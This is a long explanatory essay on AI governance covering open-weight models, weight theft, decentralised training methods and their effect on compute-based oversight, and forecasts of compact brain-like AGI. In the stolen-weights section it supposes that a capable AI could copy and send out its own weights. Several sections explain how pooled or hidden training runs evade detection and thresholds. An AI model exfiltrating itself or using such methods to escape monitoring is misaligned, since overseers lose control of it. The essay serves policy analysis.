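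The LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, November 2026) defends current open models. It identifies the main danger as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more and more capable successors until nobody can contain them. According to danielms, today's open models are not intelligent enough for this and can't work on their own for long enough, and their users lack the huge amount of compute that AI research needs. Frontier companies' internal models are far ahead, so danielms wants governments to stop frontier development but doesn't think this requires a ban on open models. The author discloses at the start that they work at a company that serves open models.

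These two arguments are compatible, because Aguirre is writing about AGI and danielms about the models of late 2026. The claim that open models aren't intelligent enough may soon be out of date. If the lag stays between three and ten months, an open model will match Claude Fable 5.2 in 2027. The claim about compute should hold for longer, but it applies only to self-improvement. Someone who wants to misuse a released model without improving it needs much less compute.

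In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but would not spend political effort on banning them now. Closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If companies learned to align their models and open models remained dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people and prepare for the danger. This depends on somebody solving alignment, which he says nobody has done yet, and on people acting quickly once warned.

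Anthropic has already tried to use such a head start. In spring 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that about five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, though they acknowledge that the open model can help defenders too. Once a vulnerability is found, someone still has to write a fix and every user has to install it, which can easily take longer than five months.

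Supporters of openness would lose a lot if companies stopped publishing models. AISI, which considers the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible, also lists the benefits: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and do safety research that requires access to the weights. They can also rely on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to two models without warning in June. Nobody can recall a released model, which is the main argument against publishing dangerous models and also one reason people want open ones.

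Other arguments concern who controls AI. Mozilla, which develops the open-source browser Firefox, has long argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) credit open models with enabling new research and giving more people access to powerful tools, but warn that current governance isn't equipped for the risks. The blog Truth on the Market regards free models as ordinary competition, in which customers will keep paying for the best closed models if they think they're worth the extra money.

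*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, because most of the capable open models are Chinese and people around the world will otherwise build on those. An American ban on publishing open models would not affect Chinese releases or any model that people have already downloaded.

Much of the disagreement is about whether some future model will be too dangerous for everyone to have, and whether its developer will know this before publishing it. Someone who expects both could support open weights today and still want companies to stop before releasing such a model. With open models a few months behind, closed models give some warning of what the next open ones will be able to do, but a developer under commercial pressure might not act on it.

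### Stolen weights

Even if every company stopped publishing its models' weights, outsiders could still obtain them. Aguirre points to a strong record of people copying, leaking and stealing AI models. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

A small group could steal a leading company's newest model, which it could not download, perhaps before the public knows that the model exists. Theft would be much harder than downloading, because the leading companies have strong reasons to protect their weights. A state's intelligence service is better placed to defeat that protection than a small group is, though an employee who already had access might not need to defeat it. If the thief kept the weights secret to use or sell them, only one more group would have the model. If the thief published them,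 the effect would be the same as a deliberate release, except that the developer would not have judged the model safe to publish.

Aguirre raises a further possibility, in which no person steals anything. A sufficiently capable AI could copy its own weights and send them out.

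## Can many small computers be pooled to train a large model?

If companies stopped releasing good models, a small group could try to pool its chips with other people's and train a model over the ordinary internet. Volunteers have lent their computers to scientific projects for decades, but a training run is much harder to split across many computers than most scientific calculations.

### Why the chips normally sit side by side

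The simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text to work out how each weight should change. The machines average their results and apply the same update before the next batch. Each update contains one number for every weight in the model. A training run can repeat this exchange hundreds of thousands of times, which is feasible over the cables inside a data centre but not over home connections.

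Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an example based on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 updates to train. Suppose each machine sends and receives 32 bits per parameter at 60 megabits a second, a typical upload speed for a home. One update then takes

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 8 \text{ days},$$

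and the whole run takes about 5,000 years. Faster chips would hardly help, because the machines would spend nearly all of that time waiting for data.

A large company can lay its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, in which each link carries a hundred million times as much data as the home connection. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose calling this "distributed" training, because one organisation coordinates it. They would keep "decentralised" for runs in which a community contributes computers without a central coordinator. No project has fully achieved this, so in practice "decentralised" refers to pooled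 runs that still have some central parts.

### Sending less data, less often

A method called DiLoCo, from 2023, lets each machine train alone for a while. All $R$ machines start from the same weights $\theta$. Machine $r$ takes $H$ steps on its own data, arrives at the weights $\theta_r$, and shares only the total change, $\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$. The new shared weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \, \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \Delta_r,$$

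where $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. (The original method also adds momentum from earlier rounds.) With 500 steps between exchanges, the traffic falls 500-fold, and the inventors of DiLoCo found only a small loss in quality.

SparseLoCo, a later version, sends even less data by compressing the changes. It divides them into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The machine keeps a record of what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

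Because the two savings multiply, exchanging data only every thirty steps and compressing it 146-fold would cut the traffic more than 4,000-fold. Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years would fall to a little over one year.

Some quality is lost, partly because the machines' copies of the model diverge when they work alone. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run on $n$ machines needs $1.5^{\log_8 n}$ times as much compute to match a centralised one, or about six times as much for 10,000 machines. This extrapolates far beyond the few machines on which the trend was measured. In practice, the loss has looked modest so far. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained across several continents, would score about 98 on Epoch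 AI's capabilities index, similar to a model from the same period trained with about as much compute.

### When the model doesn't fit

With data parallelism, every participant needs enough memory to hold the whole model. For a model with 72 billion parameters, this rules out home computers. Participants in the largest pooled run so far were each expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which rent for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Cruz points out that almost nobody could meet this requirement, although anyone was allowed to join.

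Another approach, pipeline parallelism, gives each machine a few of the model's layers, and each machine sends its intermediate results to whichever machine holds the next layers. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the computation, so machines training larger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. Pluralis, another start-up, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips around the world. This is probably the closest anyone has come to training a language model on many small computers.

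The machines in a pipeline depend on one another much more than those in a data-parallel run. Macrocosmos, where Cruz works, launched an open pipeline run with a 15-billion-parameter model in June 2025. The run failed almost immediately because of overload and deliberate attacks.

### What pooled projects have trained

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest pooled run by total compute. The company Covenant AI started the run on 12 September 2025 and coordinated it through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and about 17 contributed to each update on average. Their machines computed for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 percent of their time computing.

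Anyone could join without approval, so the project had to guard against participants claiming the reward without doing the work. A validator program tested a sample of contributions to see whether each one improved the model's predictions. It also gave a negative score to any contribution that helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, since this suggested copying.

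The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a good open model in 2023, scored 65.6 percent.

Reports of these runs usually lead with the number of parameters, which can mislead. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the amount of text matters just as much:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training FLOP |
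|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Consilience 40B (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | $7 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Grok 4 (centralised) | not public | not public | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026. The group with sixteen H100s could do as much computation as Covenant-72B required in under two and a half years, or rent the chip time for about $1 million. So pooling has not yet given anyone more compute than a well-funded start-up could buy.

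Orion-100B, from mid-2026, has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less compute. Macrocosmos ran it for two days on 48 rented chips in five American data centres to test whether a pipeline works at that size. It trained at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place, which is impressive for a pipeline over the internet. 0G, another blockchain company, advertises a 107-billion-parameter run from 2025. It presents the run as a demonstration of a training framework, whereas Covenant-72B is available to download.

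In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder called the network's decentralisation "theatre", according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Other participants restarted the system from its public code and announced a trillion-parameter run for May, but the model they released in August had 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the contest that produced it. Each entrant separately trained a copy of the current best model, which was replaced only when a challenger predicted text measurably better. After 2,163 of these comparisons, the winner averaged 62.3 percent on eleven benchmarks, compared with 57.6 for Covenant-72B. Nobody has independently reproduced these scores.

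### Whether pooled computing could catch up

In March 2025 Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). By December, Epoch AI was more optimistic, concluding that slow connections probably wouldn't stop much larger pooled runs and that getting enough chips was the harder problem.

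The largest pooled runs at that time had used $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the frontier. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs grew about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 4} \approx 5 \text{ years}.$$

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which means mid-2031.

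To see whether such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two large networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins, peaked at $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second. A hundred days at that rate would be about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is a very different workload from AI, so the operation counts aren't directly comparable. The other network, Bitcoin, has computers and buildings worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could train a model with $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't be used to train AI, but they show how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them.

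From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that pooled runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, enough for three to six more years of fast growth. That time estimate looks too long, because runs growing 20-fold a year would become 5,000 times larger in less than three years. Either way, Epoch AI doesn't expect pooled projects to reach the frontier this decade.

Evidence from 2026 supports the pessimistic side of this forecast. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a training run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP by now, but Covenant-72B is still within the range Epoch AI reported in December 2025.

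Enough chips exist in principle. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, with less than 2 percent of them in any one data centre, and most AI compute probably belongs to companies other than the leading laboratories. But those laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, and owners who can rent out their chips at a good price have little reason to lend them. Large companies can also use the new methods. Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a version of DiLoCo that can use spare chips wherever they are and combine different generations of hardware in one run.

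A pool could matter even if it can't train a frontier model. One running at Folding@home's peak rate could in theory repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about a month. Nobody has much reason to do so while Moonshot gives the model away, but if companies stopped publishing weights, pooled training might maintain the supply of new open models.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to pool than pretraining. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, and they aren't sure whether pooling was the cause.

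### What this does to oversight

Many proposals for governing AI assume that the authorities can find a frontier training run because it needs an enormous data centre. Kryś and colleagues argue that pooled training weakens this assumption, because a run spread over many sites is harder to detect and each cloud provider sees only the part on its own machines. They also argue that rules that apply above a compute threshold become harder to enforce if nobody can add up the compute used at each site. The contest behind Teutonic-I is an awkward case for such rules because entrants chose their own hardware and training time.

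Stopping a run could also be difficult. A government can order a company to switch off its data centre, but a network without a central operator might have nobody to receive the order. Today's networks aren't that decentralised. Covenant-72B relied on a validator and a commercial storage service, so the authorities would have had somebody to contact. But Bittensor's participants restarted the training system after its developers left.

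*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents its design as a direct attack on the concentration of compute, meant to let networks of smaller actors train capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade if decentralised training methods keep scaling. It also cites Mueller, who considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure.

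Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears were overstated. They argued that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, so governments can watch those companies however many buildings the compute is spread across. This is convincing for frontier models, but it doesn't cover smaller owners who pool their compute to train models well below the frontier. Epoch AI draws the more limited conclusion that rules based on large data centres can't control models small enough for pooled projects to train. That size limit is now around the level of Covenant-72B, and a network as large as Folding@home would raise it about fortyfold.

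Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls on chips to matter, because pooling changes where the chips are without reducing how many a run needs. They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall. It could limit the power of a few companies and let hospitals or other owners of private data contribute to a model without handing the data over. Governments may want the methods too. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) propose distributed training for European frontier AI and want the EU's AI Office to monitor trends in it.

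### Public projects and hidden ones

The pooled runs described so far were easy to notice. A project that needs strangers' chips has to advertise for them. Covenant AI announced its run and published intermediate versions of the model. In April 2025, while INTELLECT-2 was still training, Import AI (2025) counted 18 contributors to it in America, Australia and northern Europe.

It is easier to notice a project than to identify its participants. The figure of 70 participants in Covenant-72B is a minimum count of account numbers. Accounts can change hands, and a regulator might have to trace their owners in many countries.

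There is little evidence about hidden projects. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers hypothetical developers who arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and limits on unmonitored clusters. The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, since a successfully hidden run would be unknown.

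Secrecy removes much of the benefit of pooling. A hidden group can't recruit the public, so it has to rely on its own chips and those of people it trusts. If it has only sixteen chips, it can put them in one room and doesn't need these methods. Heim and Pilz think it unlikely that anyone could secretly assemble enough chips for a frontier run, because of the cost and the shortage of chips. The uncertain cases are those where a few trusted partners have hundreds or thousands of chips among them.

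## What if general AI needs a design nobody is watching for?

The sixteen-chip group and the pooled projects were all trying to build something like today's leading models. If general AI turned out to need a different design that used far less computing power, a government that watches data centres could miss it completely. AI researchers disagree about how likely that is, partly because they disagree about what general AI would have to be able to do.

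### Knowing things and figuring them out

Companies that build language models tend to judge progress by the tasks a model can complete. In 2019, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed instead judging a system by how efficiently it learns skills that nobody prepared it for. By that standard, a model could pass thousands of tests because its developers trained it for them and still not be very intelligent.

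Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AGI safety at Astera, takes a similar view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He uses "AGI" to mean a system that can figure out things it doesn't yet know. People have this ability. They can, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from a more intelligent being. Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever be able to do this without people, however much their developers add to them.

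Other doubters think something else is missing. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system trained to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works. He wants to build "world models", which predict the consequences of actions. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models imitate what people say instead of learning from their own experience. A regulator who took all these people seriously would have to follow several quite different kinds of research.

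The best-known survey of researchers' views comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. It asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76 percent of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question covers every current approach, though a caption in Barfield's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* narrows it to language models.

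The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent worked in academia and 19 percent in companies. They chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31 percent answered the questions about embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world through a body), and 36 percent answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* (AAAI, 2025). If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76 percent figure is based on the answers of about 150 to 170 people, who were probably more interested in AGI than the other respondents.

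The survey answers also predate most of the progress that came from reasoning models, since the panel finished its work in spring 2025. And someone who thinks scaling alone is unlikely to work could still expect a large company to succeed by scaling and adding one or two new ideas.

More than 60 percent of the respondents thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it would work partly by explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the questions about embodied AI, 75 percent agreed that a body is important for the future of AI research. AAAI's reasoning is that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share, and an agent has to act in the world to learn it. An embodied AI programme would need robots or detailed simulations, so it might be easier to notice than one that needs only a desktop computer.

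Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people who work on AI safety and policy see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. That figure is his impression, and nobody has polled them to check it. If it is roughly right, the people designing oversight are concentrating on a route that most of the researchers in the survey doubted.

Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for language models as a route to general AI. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that imitating human text has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. AI has since proved new theorems, so the ceiling is clearly higher than that in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The doubters have a better case on less well-defined work, since none of the models Epoch AI tested in November met the standard it expects of its staff.

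### A brain in a box in a basement

Byrnes uses an old phrase, "brain in a box in a basement", for his scenario. In it, a small team working on an obscure kind of AI suddenly gets it to work, and very soon has a system far more capable than any person. The team needs few chips, and the rest of the world gets almost no warning.

His main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, its folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times, and that it starts out with almost no knowledge. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution didn't have long to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used the same brain that evolved on the savannah to invent farming, computers and rockets. He therefore argues that there must be a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found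 yet. Dozens of theories claim to explain what the layers of the cortex do, but none has led to a program that does what a cortex does.

If such a design existed, somebody would probably have found it by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but some simple ideas did arrive late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. This fits his point that a solution can exist for a long time before anyone finds it, but it fits less well with his expectation that language models will only ever be research tools, like search engines. If AI can solve problems like that, it might also find the new design, and the large companies have the best AI for the search.

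Byrnes expects the last stage of development to take two years at most. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything that makes people think of AGI, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research. Even at the upper end, a team of five could finish the work in six years. *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years for language models.

He gives two main reasons for the difference. The first is that a language model gets much of its ability early by copying what people have written, and then has trouble going further. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding by itself, so whatever got it that far should also take it further. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which learned by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a great deal of work,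 but getting it far above any human took little more. The second reason is that neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on details of the brain, which would help to fill in the rest once somebody understood the outline.

In a note added to the essay in July 2026, Byrnes responds to people who cite the long history of gradual efficiency gains in language models. He thinks those gains came largely from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, and that a brain-like design wouldn't have this dependence.

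He puts the arrival of the new design at "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, and says that nobody really knows.

### The arithmetic for one gaming computer

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gives an 85 percent chance that a gaming computer bought in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better.

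Byrnes gives these chances on the assumption that people already know how to build an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and have had about three more years to make it efficient, so they don't measure how likely anybody is to build one. The estimate covers only running the finished system, and training gets a short section at the end.

The calculation starts from the brain's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. There are about $10^{14}$ of them, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If a computer needs one operation to do the work of one signal, then it needs

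$$10^{14} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 1) \times 1 = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{14} \text{ operations a second.}$$

The graphics card in the gaming computer, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, so it could just about keep up. An H100 is roughly ten times as fast.

Byrnes considers $10^{14}$ a very conservative upper limit, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods wouldn't have to imitate every nerve cell. A laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes also cites the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to write a perfectly faithful imitation of it that would run on a computer a thousand times faster, but less exact imitations ran well on ordinary computers of the 1990s. Byrnes would therefore cut the estimate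 by a factor of perhaps 100, though he says he is giving this number without justification.

He started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which allows for more signals and for up to 100 operations for each one. With the highest values, the total is $10^{17}$ operations a second, which would take about 1,200 gaming cards. The median estimate of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus was $3 \times 10^{17}$, although Byrnes suspects they had in mind a less able system that relies on brute force.

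A graphics card also reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of numbers. Most possible connections between nerve cells don't exist, so a card running a direct imitation of the brain would mostly be multiplying by zero. This objection is weaker if Byrnes is right that nobody needs a direct imitation.

### How much a brain remembers

Memory may be a bigger problem than speed. If every synapse stored one byte, a brain would hold 100 terabytes, which would fill 1,250 H100s. Byrnes argued in 2023 that the useful information comes to 10 gigabytes or less, since a person would have to learn 100 bits every second for 25 years to accumulate that much. An H100 can read through 10 gigabytes about 100 times a second. He says the brain has so many synapses because they do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations might need a thousand synapses.

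In June 2024 Byrnes added a correction after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He called his claim of 10 gigabytes shaky and said he was more comfortable with a limit of 100. That is more than the card's own memory can hold, and reading through it would take a tenth of a second instead of a hundredth. He kept his headline estimates because, in his view, a brain leaves most of its knowledge dormant at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a reminder before they recognise something.

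The second correction in the same update seems more important for anyone who wants to train such a system. A brain that is still learning may need to track a vast number of possible explanations, almost all of them wrong, in case the evidence starts to favour one. So it could need far more space while it learns than it needs for its finished knowledge.

Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, thought that training would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory it requires. He also argued that the brain's wasteful storage reduces the computation it needs, so a compressed copy would need more operations per second. Byrnes answers that GPT-3, an early language model with much more compact storage, seems to do about ten times as much thinking per operation as the brain's language areas. This comparison depends on how one measures thinking, and Byrnes admits to "vague lingering doubts".

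His greatest worry is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with more chips. In that case the first AGI would need a large cluster, and the owners of such clusters would probably build it.

### From running to training

Training a large language model takes far more compute than using it. The difference is much smaller for people, since turning a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. The forecaster Holden Karnofsky has suggested that for AI, the ratio of training to a year of work might be several hundred million. Byrnes doesn't have a good explanation for the gap, but mostly attributes it to brains and language models using different algorithms.

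If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, twenty years of learning at $10^{14}$ operations a second would come to about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The group with sixteen H100s could do that in less than four months. The result depends heavily on the first number, which is uncertain by several orders of magnitude:

| Operations a second for one brain | RTX 4090 cards needed to run it | FLOP for twenty years of learning | Time on sixteen H100s |
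|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{12}$ (Byrnes's range cut by 100) | a small part of one | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | about a day |
| $10^{14}$ (his upper limit) | 1 or 2 | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 4 months |
| $10^{17}$ (Carlsmith's highest values) | 1,200 | $6 \times 10^{25}$ | 300 years |

With the highest values, a brain-like AI would take about as much training compute as a leading language model of early 2025 and would be no easier to hide. With the other two sets of values, almost any university department could train one, and the training run would fall below the compute thresholds in the main AI laws. All three rows assume a method that nobody has found, one that would let a machine learn as well as a child does from the same amount of experience.

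In 2025 Byrnes went further and guessed that one gaming card could be enough for training from scratch as well. He doesn't defend the guess in the essay. At $10^{14}$ operations a second, twenty years of learning would take one RTX 4090 about 24 years, so finishing within months would require the hundredfold saving he didn't justify, or something like it. But he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, and the training to take a couple of weeks. On that basis he thinks tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

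### Would it really arrive without warning?

Even if the finished design needs little compute, early versions may need a lot. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that the first version of the new method will be worse and need perhaps a thousand times as much compute as a human brain. Somebody with a large cluster would get it working more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. They might also combine it with language models, so it would improve existing products before it replaced them. Governments would then have time to see what was happening, and the large companies would probably be ahead.

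The same reader questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. By his estimate, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took between 30 and 300 times as much compute. That would slow a small group down but might not stop it. If a single gaming card could train a system to a skilled human's level, 300 cards would cost less than $1 million.

Another reader argued that evolution keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, so the brain's method must consist of many parts that each helped a little. AI researchers who found some of those parts should therefore have something useful long before they found them all. A third pointed out that this may not apply to people copying a finished machine. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is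 in place.

Byrnes agrees that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. But he thinks language models already do so much that nobody will pay attention to the new method until it does something they can't, and that by then it will be nearly finished. The disagreement is largely about how long a method can be clearly promising without yet being dangerous. Language models were in that position for years, which is some evidence against him, although he would say they are the wrong example.

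Byrnes noted in 2023 that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a start-up or a university group could well make the discovery first. Its members might then spend their time improving the design on the machines they already had instead of attracting investors. Their costs would be low enough that they wouldn't need early customers, so there might be no product for anyone to notice.

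Testing the system might not help much either. A brain-like AI would keep learning after testing, so it could lack a dangerous skill when tested and acquire it later. Test results for today's language models stay valid longer because the models' weights normally stay fixed after release.

Another problem, according to Byrnes, is that most campaigns against AGI focus on language models, so researchers who want to replace language models can present themselves as allies. Many of them describe their work as a way to make AI more controllable or robust. He believes they are mostly sincere, but he considers their research the most dangerous in the field. He also thinks it is hopeless to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results.

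### Very small models that solve puzzles

In 2025 two very small models briefly beat much larger ones on a test designed to be hard for AI. They are probably the best recent evidence that a new design can let a small model perform well, but they also show how far that is from general intelligence.

The test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a model with only 27 million parameters that learned from about a thousand examples. It has two small networks, one that updates its results often and one that updates them more slowly, in an arrangement modelled on the brain.

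*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with at most 7 million parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up about as much space as a few photographs. The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. In each cycle, it revises the notes six times using the question and the current draft, then uses the notes to revise the draft. Three of these cycles make up one improvement step, and the model may take up to sixteen steps. Reusing the same small network lets it do a long calculation with few parameters.

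| Test | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55% | 87% |
| Maze-Hard | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |

On ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9 percent at the time, even with a lot of compute for each question. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, gave the Tiny Recursive Model first place among the papers. One researcher at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal created the model. She had a large company's backing, but the model was well within a hobbyist's means.

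The brain-inspired part of the first model mattered little. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, an independent analysis found that the two-network design raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 only from 35.7 to 39 percent, while training the model to improve its own earlier answers raised it from 19 to 39 percent. The inventors' model worked, but they seem to have been partly wrong about why. A government analyst who read their paper to decide which idea to watch would probably have picked the wrong one.

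Neither model is close to general. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes their tasks as supervised grid-to-grid problems, in which a model trains on many pairs of grids with known answers and then produces one grid from another. A model trained on Sudoku can't solve mazes, and none of them can read a sentence. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) points out that this approach trains a model from scratch on the competition's own kind of task, whereas the language models had learned from text on all kinds of subjects and had to handle the puzzles as well. Ordinary programs that involve no learning have solved Sudokus for decades.

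Later work has made the small models better at the same tasks. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) replaces the notes and the draft with a single set of numbers, some of which change quickly and others slowly. This version beat the published results of the Tiny Recursive Model by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 0.5 points on ARC-AGI-2. The paper also lists more than a dozen other variants, one of which solves 99.9 percent of the hard Sudokus, but all the tests it reports are still puzzles.

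Large models have overtaken the small ones on ARC. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, about ten times the Tiny Recursive Model's score. The organisers have since introduced ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver has to learn unfamiliar games by playing them. A model that turns one grid into another would need a substantial redesign to take part. A high score on any version wouldn't settle whether a system is AGI, because the main purpose of ARC, as *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* observes, is to expose what is holding AI back.

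The small models support one part of Byrnes's argument, since they show that a different algorithm can need ten thousand times fewer parameters for a particular kind of problem. But they provide no evidence that this is true of problems in general. If it were, someone would probably have published a small recursive model that handles language well. In the year and a half since the first small recursive model, the successors that Glass and colleagues review have mostly been limited to puzzles.

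### Who is looking, and who keeps count

Many of the people searching for another design are well funded and publicly known. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models. Sutskever's SSI has raised billions without releasing a product. These founders doubt that today's methods are enough, but they evidently expect to need more than a few graphics cards. The money isn't strong evidence of what AGI would need, since a famous founder can raise that much anyway and good researchers are expensive.

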